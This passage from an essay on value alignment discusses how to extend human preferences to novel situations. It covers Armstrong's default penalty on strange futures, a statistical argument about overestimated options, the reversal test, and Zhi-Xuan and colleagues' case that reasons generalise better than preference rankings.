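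They could instead treat the question as open and decide it on its merits. This fits Carlsmith's view that some choices create values. It also avoids pretending that an old rule covers a case nobody had thought of. But the people deciding might badly want cheap labour, and the servants, if they already existed, would presumably vote to go on serving.

Armstrong prefers to avoid such situations by default. When the features behind a strong preference no longer occur together, he would penalize the situation automatically and treat it as bad until there is a good reason not to. Machines without consciousness could do the servants' work, and meat grown in a vat could replace the animal that wants to be eaten. Armstrong thinks that the features traditional ideas about sexuality grouped together have already separated, and that people who accept the result on reflection can overrule the default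 penalty.

One reader gave a statistical reason for this caution. Suppose, as an invented example, that a familiar future is worth 50 points and that we know this. There are also twenty strange futures, each really worth 40, but our estimate of each is equally likely to be 30 points too high or 30 too low. The chance that all twenty estimates are too low is about one in a million:

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} \approx 0.000001.$$

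So at least one strange future will almost certainly look worth 70. If we choose whatever looks best, we will pick it and lose 10 points. A penalty of more than 20 points on every strange future would prevent this. Estimates that are too low do less damage, because they only make us miss an opportunity. The reader added that anyone who properly tracked the uncertainty in each estimate wouldn't need a separate rule.

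Another reader objected that Armstrong's default favours the status quo, and tried reversing the cases, much as Bostrom and Ord do. In the reversed case, the people of another world are happier than we are because their desires never conflict, but they cannot conceive of liberty or prestige. If we wouldn't make them more like us, it is hard to see why our own way of life should get special treatment.

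Armstrong replied that we can decline to change such people and still prefer that nobody create them. He accepts that his rule builds in a status quo bias, but thinks the bias is justified because he is trying to work out what a particular person values at a particular time. Her present values therefore have a special status, and losing them counts as a loss from her point of view. Once those values are settled, he doesn't object to large changes in the world that serve them. The reader came to agree that some bias was justified, but remained puzzled about how to reconcile it with the reversal test.

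The objection does limit what Armstrong's rule can show. A race of willing servants could adopt the same rule, find freedom just as confusing and avoid it, so the rule gives no evidence that our way of life is better than theirs. It helps people avoid irreversible mistakes by their own standards, which is a good reason to use it when they can wait. A society that waits can still create willing servants later, but once it has created them, it can't easily undo that without wronging them. The rule is of little use when the situation already exists, or when someone else will create it anyway.

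### Do reasons reach further than rankings?

A ranking of familiar options doesn't include new ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong place to start, because people construct them from reasons and values. They call preference a "thin" concept because it covers only the fact that someone puts one option above another. Concepts such as honesty, beauty and health are "thick" because they also describe what is good or bad about a thing. They argue that unless we know why someone prefers an option, we are unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would endorse.

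In one model, a person first judges the options separately by each value that matters to her, then weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can, and finally chooses. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, she has to work out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action brings it closer. She can do this for an action she has never seen before.

Reasons do seem to cover more new cases than rankings. If the woman who ranked honey above berries and roots says she likes honey because it is sweet, we have a good idea of what she will think of a sugar-free drink. If a woman opposes slavery because nobody should design a conscious being for someone else's use, her reason settles what she thinks about the willing servants, which a bare ranking of free societies above slave societies would not.

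But many people have never had to decide which reason is theirs. In every real case of slavery, they could condemn the misery, the coercion and the use of one person by another together. When they meet the willing servants, they may have to choose among these reasons for the first time. These reasons also rely on thick concepts, which can themselves fail in new cases. A woman who opposes slavery because it denies people their freedom still has to decide whether someone who has never wanted anything but to serve is free.

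People can also lack decisive reasons to prefer one option even when their concepts are adequate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may understand both options perfectly and still be unable to rank them. The researchers cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

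Forecasting is also difficult because the reasons people give may not be what motivates them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists think reasons usually justify choices rather than cause them. Asking people why they oppose slavery could show which extension of the concept they would defend, but not whether they would turn down a cheerful servant who cost nothing.
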